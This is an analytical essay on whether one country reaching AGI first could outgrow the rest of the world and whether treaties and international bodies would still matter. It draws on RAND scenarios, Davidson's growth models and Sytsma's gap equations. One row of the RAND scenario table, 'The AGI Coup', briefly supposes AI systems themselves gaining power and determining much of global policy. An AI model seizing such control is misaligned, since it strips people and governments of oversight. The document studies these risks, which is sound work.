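# Power asymmetry after a first AGI breakthrough, and whether international institutions would still matter

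## The scenario, and what it would mean for an institution to stay relevant

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the work people do. The American and Chinese governments both treat a lead in AI as a source of national power, and there is a growing literature on what would happen if one country reached AGI well before the rest. Some of it is about how fast that country's economic output could grow and whether others could catch up. The rest is part of an older debate about why states keep their agreements, and how much treaties and international organisations matter once one member is far stronger than the others.

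### From a breakthrough to a strained agreement

In this scenario, one country, the leader, builds AGI first. It uses the systems in offices and laboratories and, as far as robots and factories allow, in physical production, so its output grows faster. Other countries, the followers, keep growing at roughly their old pace and become smaller relative to the leader every year. Agreements that these countries signed as rough equals then come under strain.

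The strain arises because the terms of an agreement depend on what each party would get by walking away, its outside option. Suppose two countries of equal size open their markets to each other. Each gains access to a market as large as its own, so each would lose a lot by quitting. If one later grows to nine times the size of the other, it hardly needs the small market, while the small country needs the large market more than ever. The large country can now credibly threaten to leave, even though the text of the treaty hasn't changed.

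Any of these steps could fail. Analysts at the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argue that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because the systems would have to do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and the state would have to apply them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI’s Economic Winners* (2026) cites a Microsoft measure of how many people use generative AI, on which the United States ranks twenty-fourth, well behind the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. The ranking suggests that invention and adoption need not happen in the same place, but it is weak evidence about AGI because a count of users doesn't measure how much work the AI does.

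Followers might also buy, copy or steal what the leader has. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND, leaves open whether a fast follower could get most of the benefit or whether a shortage of computing power would hold it back.

Expecting such a sequence can do harm even if it never happens. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) describes a serious security risk in an all-out race between states that each believe the first to AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

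### What counts as AGI, and as an advantage

Pavel and colleagues define AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can perform. Some economists set the bar higher. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), another RAND study, quotes Korinek and Suh, who require AI to perform all the tasks humans can, and Restrepo, for whom AGI lets an economy complete all relevant work with computing systems. Because Pavel and colleagues' definition covers only intellectual tasks, a system that can design a power station but can't pour the concrete would qualify. A leader that had only such systems would still have to wait for people to build the station.

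These definitions can affect the advice people give governments. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought there was, which depended on what they took AGI to be. Those who believed it gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures.

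A first-mover advantage is a head start in AI capability, use or hardware. Sytsma's definition includes a time limit, but in ordinary usage the term doesn't specify how long the head start lasts, and people usually argue about its length. Two other terms describe a lead that has become something worse for everyone else.

The term *decisive strategic advantage* comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the 2014 wording that Sytsma quotes, it means technological and other advantages sufficient to enable whoever holds them to "achieve complete world domination".

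Sytsma coined the term *decisive economic advantage* to describe a process rather than a position. Better AI leads to wider use, which brings in experience and money, and the money buys more hardware. If these feedbacks are strong enough, the gaps in productivity and income widen until no policy open to the follower can restore the balance in time to matter, barring a large outside shock. Sceptics, as Sytsma describes them, expect diffusion, imitation and mobile capital to erode the lead before that happens.

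A country could have a decisive strategic advantage without a decisive economic advantage, or the reverse. A country that found a way to disable every rival's nuclear weapons might hold the first with an ordinary economy. A country whose economy was pulling permanently ahead of its rivals' would hold the second even if their missiles still deterred it from attacking them. Sytsma also separates the capacity to dominate from the intention to do so. This distinction matters for institutions because a leading country that could ignore a treaty may still see reasons to keep it.

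### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year, and the doubling time is the number of years output takes to double. At a steady growth rate *g*, the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*). When the rate is low, this is very roughly 70 divided by the percentage. At 3 percent a year, output doubles in about 23 years.

For a faster rate, one can borrow a figure from Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*. He compared a future in which AI only assists people with one in which autonomous AI agents join the research workforce. Where agents made up at least 90 percent of that workforce, growth ran 25 or more percentage points higher by 2045. His model compares two paths for AI development, not two rival countries, so the figure serves here only as an illustration. Suppose a follower grows at 3 percent and a leader at 28 percent,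 and both start with an output of 100:

| Year | Follower (3%) | Leader (28%) | Leader ÷ follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 116 | 344 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 134 | 1,181 | 8.8 |
| 20 | 181 | 13,938 | 77 |

The leader's economy doubles every 2.8 years, while the follower's grows by a third in a decade. After that decade, the follower is no poorer than it would have been otherwise, but it has lost most of its bargaining power in any negotiation that depends on relative size.

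A follower that starts late falls much less far behind than one that grows permanently more slowly. If the follower had grown at 3 percent for one year and then at 28 percent like the leader, its output would have stayed at about 80 percent of the leader's.

That reassurance weakens if growth is superexponential, meaning that the yearly growth rate keeps rising and each doubling takes less time than the last. If successive doublings take eight, four, two and one years, output rises sixteenfold in 15 years. With a constant doubling time of eight years, it would rise less than fourfold. On the superexponential path, a follower that stays one year behind has a smaller fraction of the leader's output each year, because the leader's latest year of growth is always its fastest so far.

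### Treaties, international bodies and three tests of relevance

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Many treaties let a party leave after giving notice. No world police force exists to enforce treaties. If a state breaks one, the others can protest, retaliate, go to a court whose jurisdiction the parties have accepted, or do nothing.

An international body is a standing organisation that states set up, usually by treaty, with its own members, staff, budget and rules for making decisions. The United Nations Security Council can authorise the use of force. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The International Telecommunication Union coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits so that countries' signals don't interfere with each other. The word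 "institution" covers both these bodies and sets of agreed rules, including treaties, that have no staff.

An institution's survival is a poor sign of its relevance, because its delegates can keep meeting for decades after everyone has stopped listening to them. Three questions are a better test.

- **Does the institution change what the leader does?** The comparison is with what the leader would have done anyway. A ban on a weapon that the leader never wanted does not pass, however faithfully the leader observes it.
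- **Does it change what others do?** Followers might pool their computing power, agree on a common export policy, or hold back from an arms race because inspectors assure each of them that the neighbours are holding back too. The leader need not take part.
- **Does it supply something states still need?** Examples are common technical standards, inspection reports that both sides believe, and a channel for talking in a crisis. An enormous economy still has aircraft that land at foreign airports.

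An institution can pass one of these tests and fail the rest. Inspectors may keep half a dozen followers from arming against each other even if the leader refuses inspection. Whether an institution changes the leader's behavior is the hardest question to settle, partly because nobody can observe how the same country would act without the treaty, and partly because strong states help write the rules. If the leader drafted a treaty to fit its own plans, its compliance is weak evidence that the treaty changed what it did.

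### RAND's eight scenarios

Pavel and colleagues give the fullest picture of how widely outcomes could vary. They reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios, and revised them after interviewing 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, some of them former policymakers. The resulting eight scenarios differ along two axes. The first is how centralised AGI development is, with either a single actor leading or several racing closely. The second is the geopolitical result, in which AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because something halts the work. They chose the scenarios for their impact, not their likelihood, so the number in which one country dominates doesn't indicate how probable that outcome is.

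| Scenario | Who develops AGI | Who gains | What becomes of cooperation between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several countries | The United States and its allies | Allies align their rules and jointly deny chips to rivals |
| Cold War 2 | The United States and China, about level | China, which erases the American edge | Rivalry leaves little room for coordination |
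| The Wild Frontier | Many states, companies and other groups | Nonstate actors, at the expense of states | Controls on chips and models fail |
| The Corked Bottle | Several actors, until a treaty restricts them | Nobody clearly | Both great powers sign the treaty and evade it |
| The New ’90s | The United States | The United States | Washington decides who gets access |
| Authoritarian Advantage | China leads in putting AGI to use | China | Chinese partnerships spread and American alliances weaken |
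| The AGI Coup | A few companies | The AI systems themselves | AI systems determine much of global policy |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | The United States is pulling ahead | Nobody; conflict halts the work | China may threaten or use force, perhaps over Taiwan |

The New '90s comes closest to the four steps above. Foreign developers trail the United States by more than a year in creating AGI and by years in applying it, while American growth and military strength compound. It differs from the coalition scenario mainly in that the United States is far more self-reliant and grants access on its own terms. In the coalition scenario, the United States cannot cut rivals off from advanced chips on its own, because the supply chain runs through allied countries, and a quarrel among the allies could undo the arrangement. An agreement with allies would therefore pass the test about the leader's conduct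 in the coalition scenario but might well fail it in The New '90s, even with equally impressive American technology.

In the Corked Bottle scenario, an AI accident, perhaps one that damages critical infrastructure, frightens governments into restricting AGI development and opening their data centres to international monitors. Verification is patchy, and the United States and China both keep funding forbidden work. Pavel and colleagues suppose that partial compliance still slows that work significantly, and that the restrictions keep AGI away from nonstate groups. On those assumptions, the treaty changes the behaviour of the strongest states and of others, despite the cheating. A real treaty with such weak verification might not last long, and Pavel and colleagues describe this world as highly unstable.

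In Mushroom Cloud Computing, Chinese leaders conclude that they are about to fall behind permanently and take radical steps before anyone has won the race to AGI. Pavel and colleagues compare this with Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor under pressure from American sanctions. They note that China, unlike Japan in 1941, has nuclear weapons and deep ties to the world economy, either of which might restrain it. In their account, the perception that AGI will be decisive could by itself start a conflict, whatever the technology can really do.

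The grid has gaps, some of which Pavel and colleagues acknowledge. Most of their interviewees were AI experts, who may have given technical factors too much weight. The grid includes the case in which the United States and China rise together only under other outcomes, and third countries appear mainly as allies, customers or bystanders. Pavel and colleagues also assume that AGI is possible, so only politics or war can stop it in their scenarios. *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), does include a "Plateau" in which AI reaches technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications.

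### Where the race stands in late 2026

The United States leads in AI and China is second. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, writing in The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead, with roughly seven times China's computing capacity, but he gives China the advantage in electricity and construction. About 37 percent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32 percent for American ones, according to CFR. There is much less agreement about how far off AGI is. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that President Trump, at a summit in Shenzhen in November, called the United States the world leader in "superintelligence", a word that Pavel and colleagues reserve for machines that far outperform humans in every field. *AI 2027*,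 a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, puts the decisive advances around 2027. A January 2024 survey of AI researchers that Pavel and colleagues cite gives a 50 percent chance that machines could automate all human tasks by 2047, but its respondents had not seen the systems released since. In CFG's Plateau, AGI does not arrive. These differences come partly from disagreement about the technology and partly from people using the same words for different things.

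## Whether one country could outgrow all the others combined

The United States, the world's largest economy, produces about a quarter of world output. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country that led in AI could go from a share like that to more than 99 percent. He thinks it probably could, but only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology, and he doesn't know whether any country would do so. He considers only the economics, not the chance that rivals would use force to stop the leader, and he calls his conclusions "lightly held".

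### How output could feed on itself

An economy can invest in more factories, but it can't produce more workers the same way. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, writes the output of an industrial economy as Y = A F(K, L), where Y is output, A is technology, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and F describes how capital and labour combine. Because L grows slowly, each extra unit of capital adds less than the one before, just as a second excavator adds little for a firm with only one driver.

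After AGI the formula becomes Y = A F(K, L + M), where M is computers and robots that can do whatever workers do. Korinek assumes that robots able to do any physical job arrive soon after AGI. The firm can then build a robot driver as well as the excavator, and an economy that doubles both K and M can roughly double its output.

This alone gives fast growth, but it doesn't make growth accelerate. Suppose four dollars of capital, including robots and computers, yield one dollar of output a year, and the country invests 40 percent of its output in more of the same. Ignoring wear and tear, its capital and output grow by 10 percent every year. For the growth rate to rise, each dollar of capital has to become more productive. If better designs doubled what a dollar of capital yields, investing the same 40 percent would produce 20 percent growth. A richer economy can run more machine researchers,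 who may find those designs sooner. The superexponential path requires both the investment loop and the research loop. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

To show what the two loops might do to countries of different sizes, he first imagines that they neither trade nor learn from one another, and gives each of them the same equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

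Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time, and k sets how strongly size feeds back into growth. The growth rate at any moment works out as k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. With k = 0.01 and starting sizes of 2 and 1, the results are:

| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's output | Follower's growth rate | Leader ÷ follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
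| 0 | 2 | 2% | 1 | 1% | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 4% | 1.33 | 1.3% | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 10% | 1.67 | 1.7% | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 100% | 1.96 | 2% | 51 |

In year 50 the denominator reaches zero and the leader's output becomes infinite, so no real economy could follow the equation that far. Davidson accepts that growth would stop at the limits of technology. The followers would then catch up, unless the leader had used its lead to take something they could not get back, such as most of the solar energy in space.

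His argument does not require infinite growth. In another of his examples, one country starts with an economy 50 percent larger than its rival's. At today's 3 percent growth, the rival needs about 14 years to reach the leader's present size. If both countries follow the same accelerating path, the rival stays 14 years behind, and once output doubles every two years, that lag amounts to seven doublings. The leader's economy is then 128 times as large as the rival's and makes up more than 99 percent of their combined output.

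The weak point in the argument is the assumption that a country's growth depends on its own size. This is not even roughly true today. Small countries don't fall steadily behind large ones, because they buy the large ones' machines and use their ideas. Davidson considers both channels as objections.

### Trade, and the need for half of world output

If countries trade freely, a research result or a cheap robot in one of them helps the rest, so their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. Suppose the United States, with 25 percent of world output, stopped trading while everyone else continued. Under Davidson's equation, with k = 0.01 and starting sizes of 1 and 3, the others would be 21 times as large as the United States by year 30, and the American share of world output would be under 5 percent. This assumes that the whole world gets the new AI at once, which understates the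 leader's advantage, but it shows why Davidson gives up the claim that the biggest country wins automatically. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can stop trading with the others and still outgrow them.

Davidson doubts that the United States could use trade to grow past half of the world economy by striking a good bargain with each foreign country in turn. While its share is below half, refusing to trade would leave it shrinking towards irrelevance, so it can't demand much. He also points out that a century of American trade has not produced such a majority.

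Davidson suggests two ways a country could pass the threshold. One is for a lead in AI to raise its share of world output. Britain's share rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 percent to 8, and he says a similar gain would put the United States at about 70 percent.

If the United States multiplied its ratio to the rest of the world by eight, as Britain did, its share of world output would rise from 25 percent to 73 percent. The ratio is now 1 to 3, and it would become 8 to 3, or 8 parts out of 11. The same method takes China from 20 percent to two thirds. The eightfold gain has to apply to the ratio because eight times a 25 percent share would be 200 percent. This is a fair use of the British case, since Britain's own ratio rose slightly more than eightfold, from 1:99 to 8:92.

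The comparison is much weaker on timing. Britain outgrew everyone else by about half a percent a year on average over four centuries. To make the same gain in 20 years, the United States would have to outgrow the rest of the world by about 11 percent a year. Britain also started with such a small share of the world's output that its rise hardly reduced the share of other countries. The British case shows that a technological lead can go with a large change in relative size, but it is poor evidence that a country could go from a quarter of the world's output to three quarters in a generation.

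The other way to exceed half of world output is to form an alliance. Davidson lists the United States at about 25 percent, the European Union at 15, Japan at 4, Britain at 3, Canada at 2 and Australia at 1.5. These shares total 50.5 percent, so the bloc would fall below half without Australia.

A bare majority of world output would also take a long time to become a large lead. If two blocs started with 50.5 and 49.5 percent and followed the equation with sizes of 1.02 and 1, the larger would have only about 55 percent after 90 years, when it would already be growing at 12 percent a year. Even modest extra growth during that time could put the smaller bloc ahead. An advantage could begin at half of world output, but a bloc would need a good deal more than that to be safe.

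### The price of cutting off suppliers

A growing economy needs roads, robots, solar panels and thousands of other things, and no country makes all of them. Treating output as one number hides this. Advanced chips are the hardest for one country to make alone. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures many of the most advanced chips. A leading country that stopped trading would have to rediscover what such firms know.

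Davidson accepts that the leader would lose a lot by cutting off trade, but argues that it might do so anyway. In his example, a sudden break cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level, so a leader that began with more than half of the world's output would still have more than half. The leader might instead loosen its ties gradually, so that its output grew more slowly for a while but never fell. Or it could threaten a break to get a trade deal that spared everyone the loss and still let it pull ahead.

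Whether the loss is bearable depends almost entirely on how fast the economy is growing. At 3 percent a year, an economy that falls to one third of its size takes 37 years to recover, and no elected government would survive proposing that. Recovery takes four and a half years at 28 percent growth, and 19 months if output doubles every year. Davidson is assuming growth at the fast end of this range when he writes that a few weeks of slower growth might seem a small sacrifice for dominance. His reply works if growth is already explosive, but not if the leader still needs foreign suppliers to reach that point.

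The result also depends on the assumption that both sides lose equally. Suppose the leader starts with 60 percent of world output. If its output falls to a fifth of its earlier level while everyone else's falls to a third, its share after the break is 47 percent, below the threshold that made leaving attractive. A country that specialised in software and bought its hardware abroad might well lose more than its suppliers.

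### Who would be excluded next

If a hundred people each controlled one percent of output, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. But 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc and prefer a world where nobody is excluded.

Forethought lists four ways this restraint could fail. The members might take the risk, as people who stage coups do. A shared ideology such as liberal democracy might hold them together, with no equally strong cause for a smaller group to form around. They might use AI to make binding promises never to split. Or the bloc might be a single country, whose government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away. Davidson finds the shared ideology and single-country cases most convincing.

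The fourth is the stronger of the two, since governments routinely keep their territory together. The appeal to ideology looks weaker for the alliance he has in mind. Once the authoritarian countries no longer counted, the United States would have 25 of the bloc's 50.5 points, just under half. A small further gain would let it outgrow Europe and Japan, after they had helped it outgrow China. Allied governments can see this too, and would presumably want guarantees before joining. Binding commitments enforced by AI would help, but nobody has built a system that could hold a superpower to them.

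### What slower growth would do

All of this assumes that growth becomes very fast. The results of Sytsma's 2025 model are more moderate and depend heavily on how fast growth is.

Sytsma calls the future in which AI only assists people "Tool World" and the one with autonomous agents "Agent World", and he calibrates both mainly to the United States. In Agent World, firms can buy computing hardware and run AI workers on it, so the number of workers rises with the stock of hardware. Some of these AI workers do research, and after a starting year between 2026 and 2030 they can multiply faster than the hardware does. Sytsma acknowledges that many of the settings are guesses, such as the number of people whose work one AI agent can do, which ranges from one to ten. He therefore ran the model 1,000 times with different combinations of settings, simulating 2025 to 2045 each time.

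Average growth was 5.8 percent a year in Agent World, 2.0 percent in Tool World, and 1.8 percent in a baseline without AI. Sytsma reports Agent World's advantage over Tool World, which is 3.8 percentage points. Its advantage over the baseline is 4.0 points.

Suppose one country alone had agents, everyone else had tools, and the gap lasted 20 years. A country with 25 percent of world output starts at one third the size of the rest of the world combined. Growing 3.8 percent a year faster, it would reach 0.70 of their size after 20 years, or 41 percent of world output. If the others had no useful AI, its share would be 42 percent. Either would be a very large shift in economic weight, but the rest of the world combined would still be bigger. Growing 3.8 percent a year faster, the leader would need almost 30 years to reach half of world output and about 150 to reach 99 percent.

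Individual runs vary widely around the average. Sytsma's median gap is 2.6 points, which gives the leader 36 percent of world output. In about 2 percent of the runs, the tools do slightly better than the agents. In a few others, growth explodes, which raises the average size of the economy in 2045 to 3.55 times that of Tool World. A leader 3.55 times as large as it would otherwise have been would hold 54 percent of world output. Whether the leader passes half therefore depends on which average one uses. The median is the better guide to an ordinary outcome, and it leaves the leader well short of half. The explosive runs matter more for the risk of domination, but the model can't show how likely they are, because Sytsma chose the ranges of the most important settings with little or no evidence.

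Economists who make forecasts are even more cautious. From October 2025 to February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year, both around 2030 and around 2050. That is above most official and private forecasts for the next few years, which cluster near 2 percent, but it is far from explosive growth.

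On average, the economists gave a 47 percent chance to "moderate" progress by 2030, in which AI can handle almost all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person five days. They gave a further 14 percent to "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and robots can work in any home or factory. The rapid scenario is close to AGI, if not past it. Even when asked to assume this scenario, the median economist predicted growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same survey, puts the economists' 80 percent range for that case at 1 to 7 percent.

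If the United States grew at 3.5 percent a year for 20 years while everyone else grew at 2.5, its share of world output would rise from 25 percent to 29. At 7 percent, the top of the range these economists consider likely, its share would reach 44 percent, still less than half.

Electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity, and many economists expect the same of AI. Some doubt that a rich economy could sustain double-digit growth at all, since none has done so before. Power plants, chips and data centres take years to build, and an ageing population, trade wars and lower immigration would also slow growth.

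These reasons are sensible, but not all of them address Davidson's argument. A shrinking workforce matters less if machines can do the work. The slow spread of electricity is a weaker precedent for a technology that could install itself, and the fact that past economies didn't grow at double-digit rates is weak evidence about an economy unlike any of them. The time it takes to build power plants and factories is a much better objection, because it limits growth even when labour is plentiful.

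Karger and colleagues also found that disagreement about the long run was mostly over how very capable AI would affect the economy, and much less over how soon it would arrive. The two camps may therefore still disagree after better models arrive. The published estimates they review differ just as widely. Acemoglu estimates that AI will add around 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. Erdil and Besiroglu give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI that can broadly replace human labour is developed.

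Other surveys have similar but less detailed results. In Clark Center's *AI and Growth*, 46 percent of a panel of American economists, with responses weighted by confidence, agreed that AI would substantially raise income growth in the United States and Western Europe over ten years, and 47 percent were uncertain. European economists answered almost identically. Kishor reports in *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* that the median forecast for American productivity growth over ten years rose from 1.3 percent in 2023 to 1.8 percent in early 2026.

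Hardly any of these questions concern the gap between countries, which is what matters here. One that does is from a Financial Times survey of 183 people in China, Europe and the United States. Just 21 percent thought the American lead in productivity would shrink, according to Semafor's *Economists expect AI to boost US productivity* (2026). The rest presumably expected it to hold or widen, but a steady lead would not raise any country's share of world output from 25 percent to 50.

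### How fast followers could copy

Davidson thinks the best objection to his argument is that other countries can copy the leader. The leader has to make discoveries, which is slow and expensive, while the countries behind can adopt what already works. Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States this way for long stretches of the twentieth century.

AI has followed the same pattern so far. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph showing that results improved with more computing per question. Davidson thinks this announcement by itself made such systems much easier to reproduce. The Chinese company DeepSeek then built its R1 model by copying American training techniques and improving on them. Selling access to a model reveals more, because customers can train their own models on its answers. Spies and hackers also steal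 what companies don't sell. Hardware designs spread too, because a government can hardly prevent foreigners from obtaining a single robot or chip to take apart.

Dan Wang's estimate that American laboratories are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones gives a rough idea of how long all this takes at present. The economic value of such a lead depends on the speed of growth. Suppose two countries are the same size and follow the same path, one of them a few months late:

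| Growth of output | Leader ÷ follower, six months' lag | Leader ÷ follower, nine months' lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 28% a year | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| Doubling every year | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Doubling every three months | 4 | 8 |
| Doubling every month | 64 | 512 |

A nine-month lag is trivial at any growth rate an economy has ever sustained. It becomes decisive only when output doubles in a few months. The table also overstates the leader's advantage, because a country nine months behind in building models may be less far behind in using them, or even ahead.

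To outgrow the world, the leader would have to lengthen the lag or at least keep it from shrinking, but its own companies would shorten it by selling abroad. When an American firm sells a new machine to a Brazilian one, both firms gain. Other people in Brazil also learn something about how the machine works, which the American firm does not charge for and has no reason to care about. Thousands of such sales would make both the United States and the rest of the world richer while reducing the American share of the total. A government that wanted to protect that share would have to forbid sales that benefit its own citizens. Davidson thinks a democracy would find this hard to accept, particularly if the excluded buyers were in other democracies. A small group that had seized power would have fewer scruples, and Davidson names a coup as one of the two most plausible routes to domination, along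 with an American-led bloc that tries to outgrow authoritarian countries.

He sees export controls on AI chips as an early step on that second route. The controls limit how much computing a follower can do, which is a sensible target. In Sytsma's simulations, the two settings that best predict how far agents outpace tools are the number of AI workers a unit of hardware can support and the share of output a country invests in hardware. A follower short of chips would have fewer AI researchers and AI workers, however good its ideas.

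Algorithms matter as well as chips, though. Korinek cites an estimate that better algorithms made AI systems about 2.5 times as efficient every year. At that rate, a follower with one seventh of the leader's computing power, which is Wang's rough figure for China, would need a little over two years to do on its own hardware what the leader can do today. China's actual lag is well under half of that. Perhaps its laboratories use a larger share of their computing power for their best models, or know-how reaches China more easily than chips do. The controls also give Chinese companies a strong reason to make their own chips, and Davidson expects them to learn from TSMC's innovations when they do.

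A laboratory could also withhold its strongest model from sale. Outsiders then couldn't train on its answers or use it for their own research, and would have to copy from the laboratory's earlier releases. This would probably slow them more than a chip ban alone. But the laboratory would earn nothing from selling that model, and would lose customers to any competitor that offered one nearly as good. Withholding therefore works best for a laboratory with no close rival, or for a group of laboratories whose government requires all of them to do it.

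### AI advice for German factories

The leader would have plenty of mental labour after AGI, but most of the world's factories, machines, raw materials and skilled manual workers would still be in other countries. Davidson expects American AI companies to sell their services to the owners of those factories, machines and materials, because both sides would gain so much. He imagines workers in Germany following instructions from AI systems to build better robots with the machines they already have.

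Robots made in German factories would build the next generation of robots in Germany too, and so on, and the same would happen in every country that had factories to start from. Davidson concludes that most manufacturing after AGI would take place outside the United States, even if the United States had a big lead in AI. Stopping the spread of technology would then be very hard, because the technology would have been abroad from the day it was made.

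How much Germany earned from this would depend on competition among the sellers. If AI advice added 100 million euros to a factory's output, a single American supplier could charge nearly all of it. Several suppliers would undercut one another until the price fell towards the cost of running the computers, and the factory's owner would keep most of the gain. In both cases the production would count towards German GDP, which measures production in a country regardless of who owns it, and the German government could tax it. GDP could therefore mislead, because if American investors bought up the factories, Germany might have a large GDP and little control over it. Davidson himself raises that possibility, and adds that American companies could instruct their AI systems not to help foreigners copy anything.

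Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks Davidson overrates copying. He accepts that companies would sell abroad, but argues that people take products apart at human speed. If engineers need six months to understand a new robot and build their own version, a leader whose research runs at a hundred times the normal pace will have made fifty years of ordinary progress in that time, and the copy will already be obsolete. He also expects leaks to stop, because once AI systems do the research, no human employee will know the secrets and foreign governments will have nobody to bribe.

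Davidson replies that the engineers would have AI too. If AI makes designing something from scratch a hundred times faster, it should speed up copying at least as much, because a copier starts with a working example. He also suspects that technology spreads mostly through ordinary sales and publication, and only a little through spying and hacking.

So Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree mostly about how good the followers' AI would be. Kokotajlo imagines the leader having superhuman AI while everyone else is months from having it. In *AI 2027*, when the leader's research runs at a hundred times normal speed, a project six months behind does not yet have AI as good as the best human researchers. Davidson concedes that a six-month lead could then give the leader a thousand times as many researchers, each also thinking faster and better than the followers', and that German firms using second-rate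 AI might well fail to catch up.

He doesn't think those conditions would last. The leader's software progress would eventually slow, and the followers would roughly catch up. They could recover if the world still had years of factory-building ahead, but Kokotajlo expects the building to happen too fast for that. The leader would have to double its physical capital about every four months to go from a quarter of the world's total to half within six months while everyone else stood still. Davidson estimates a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, though he thinks faster doubling is possible once AI has improved further.

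Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. A company would find it easier than a country to avoid trades that helped its rivals. Suppose it has a monopoly on the best AI for nine months and starts with $1 trillion worth of machines, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. The company would have to double its machines every month to overtake everyone before the monopoly ended. If doubling took a year, it would finish with only $1.7 trillion. Davidson still thinks the company is unlikely to succeed, but less unlikely than he first thought, because he now expects the race to start later, when AI is better at designing machines.

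Kokotajlo's argument is sound for a leader that has superhuman AI to itself and can use it to build factories within months. No country is close to that position now, since companies sell their models across borders and the country in second place is less than a year behind. If growth speeds up gradually from here, followers should have time to buy or copy most of what they need, and Davidson's expectation is more plausible. A sudden, secret acceleration would favour Kokotajlo's argument.

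If the United States formed an alliance that included Germany, the German factories would be on the side that was pulling ahead. The United States could let its technology spread to Germany, Japan and the Netherlands while denying it to China, which is easier than denying it to everyone. But it would be building up its allies' economies along with its own, and it would need nearly all of them in the alliance to keep their combined output above half of the world's.

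## RAND's model of when an early lead becomes permanent

Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about whether followers would copy a leading country faster than it pulled ahead. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma models both tendencies and works out which prevails under different assumptions. He finds that a lead could keep widening even if AI never speeds up its own development. The leader might learn enough from wide use of AI to stay ahead, or earn enough from it to buy hardware that the follower can't match. In his simulations, though, these routes rarely lead to extreme dominance, and nearly all the extreme outcomes depend on assuming an intelligence explosion.

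### Three gaps and three equations

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, each of which can be a country or an alliance. Three gaps separate them. The technology gap, Δx, is how much better the leader's AI and production methods are. The deployment gap, Δz, is how much more the leader's economy gains from using AI. The hardware gap, Δh, is how much more capacity the leader has to run AI, including chips, data centres and the electricity for them.

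Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means that the blocs are level, 0.69 that the leader has twice as much as the follower, 1.61 five times as much, and 4.61 a hundred times as much. The equations give the yearly change in each gap:

Change in Δx = φ + λxΔx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

Change in Δz = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × (the excess of Δz over Δh, if any)

Change in Δh = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

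| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | How the technology gap affects its own growth: below zero, copying closes it; above zero, there is an intelligence explosion | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
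| β | How much wider use of AI improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much higher income speeds up the growth of hardware | 0.003 to 0.10 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Δy | The gap in income per person | An outcome |

If λx is −0.14 and nothing else acts on the technology gap, the gap halves in about five years. The β term counteracts this, because people learn from AI systems in use. They can learn only from systems they have the machines to run, so the equation uses the hardware gap or the deployment gap, whichever is smaller. Hardware is "scarce" in this model when the leader's advantage in deployment is larger than its advantage in hardware.

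The income gap has an equation of its own:

Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

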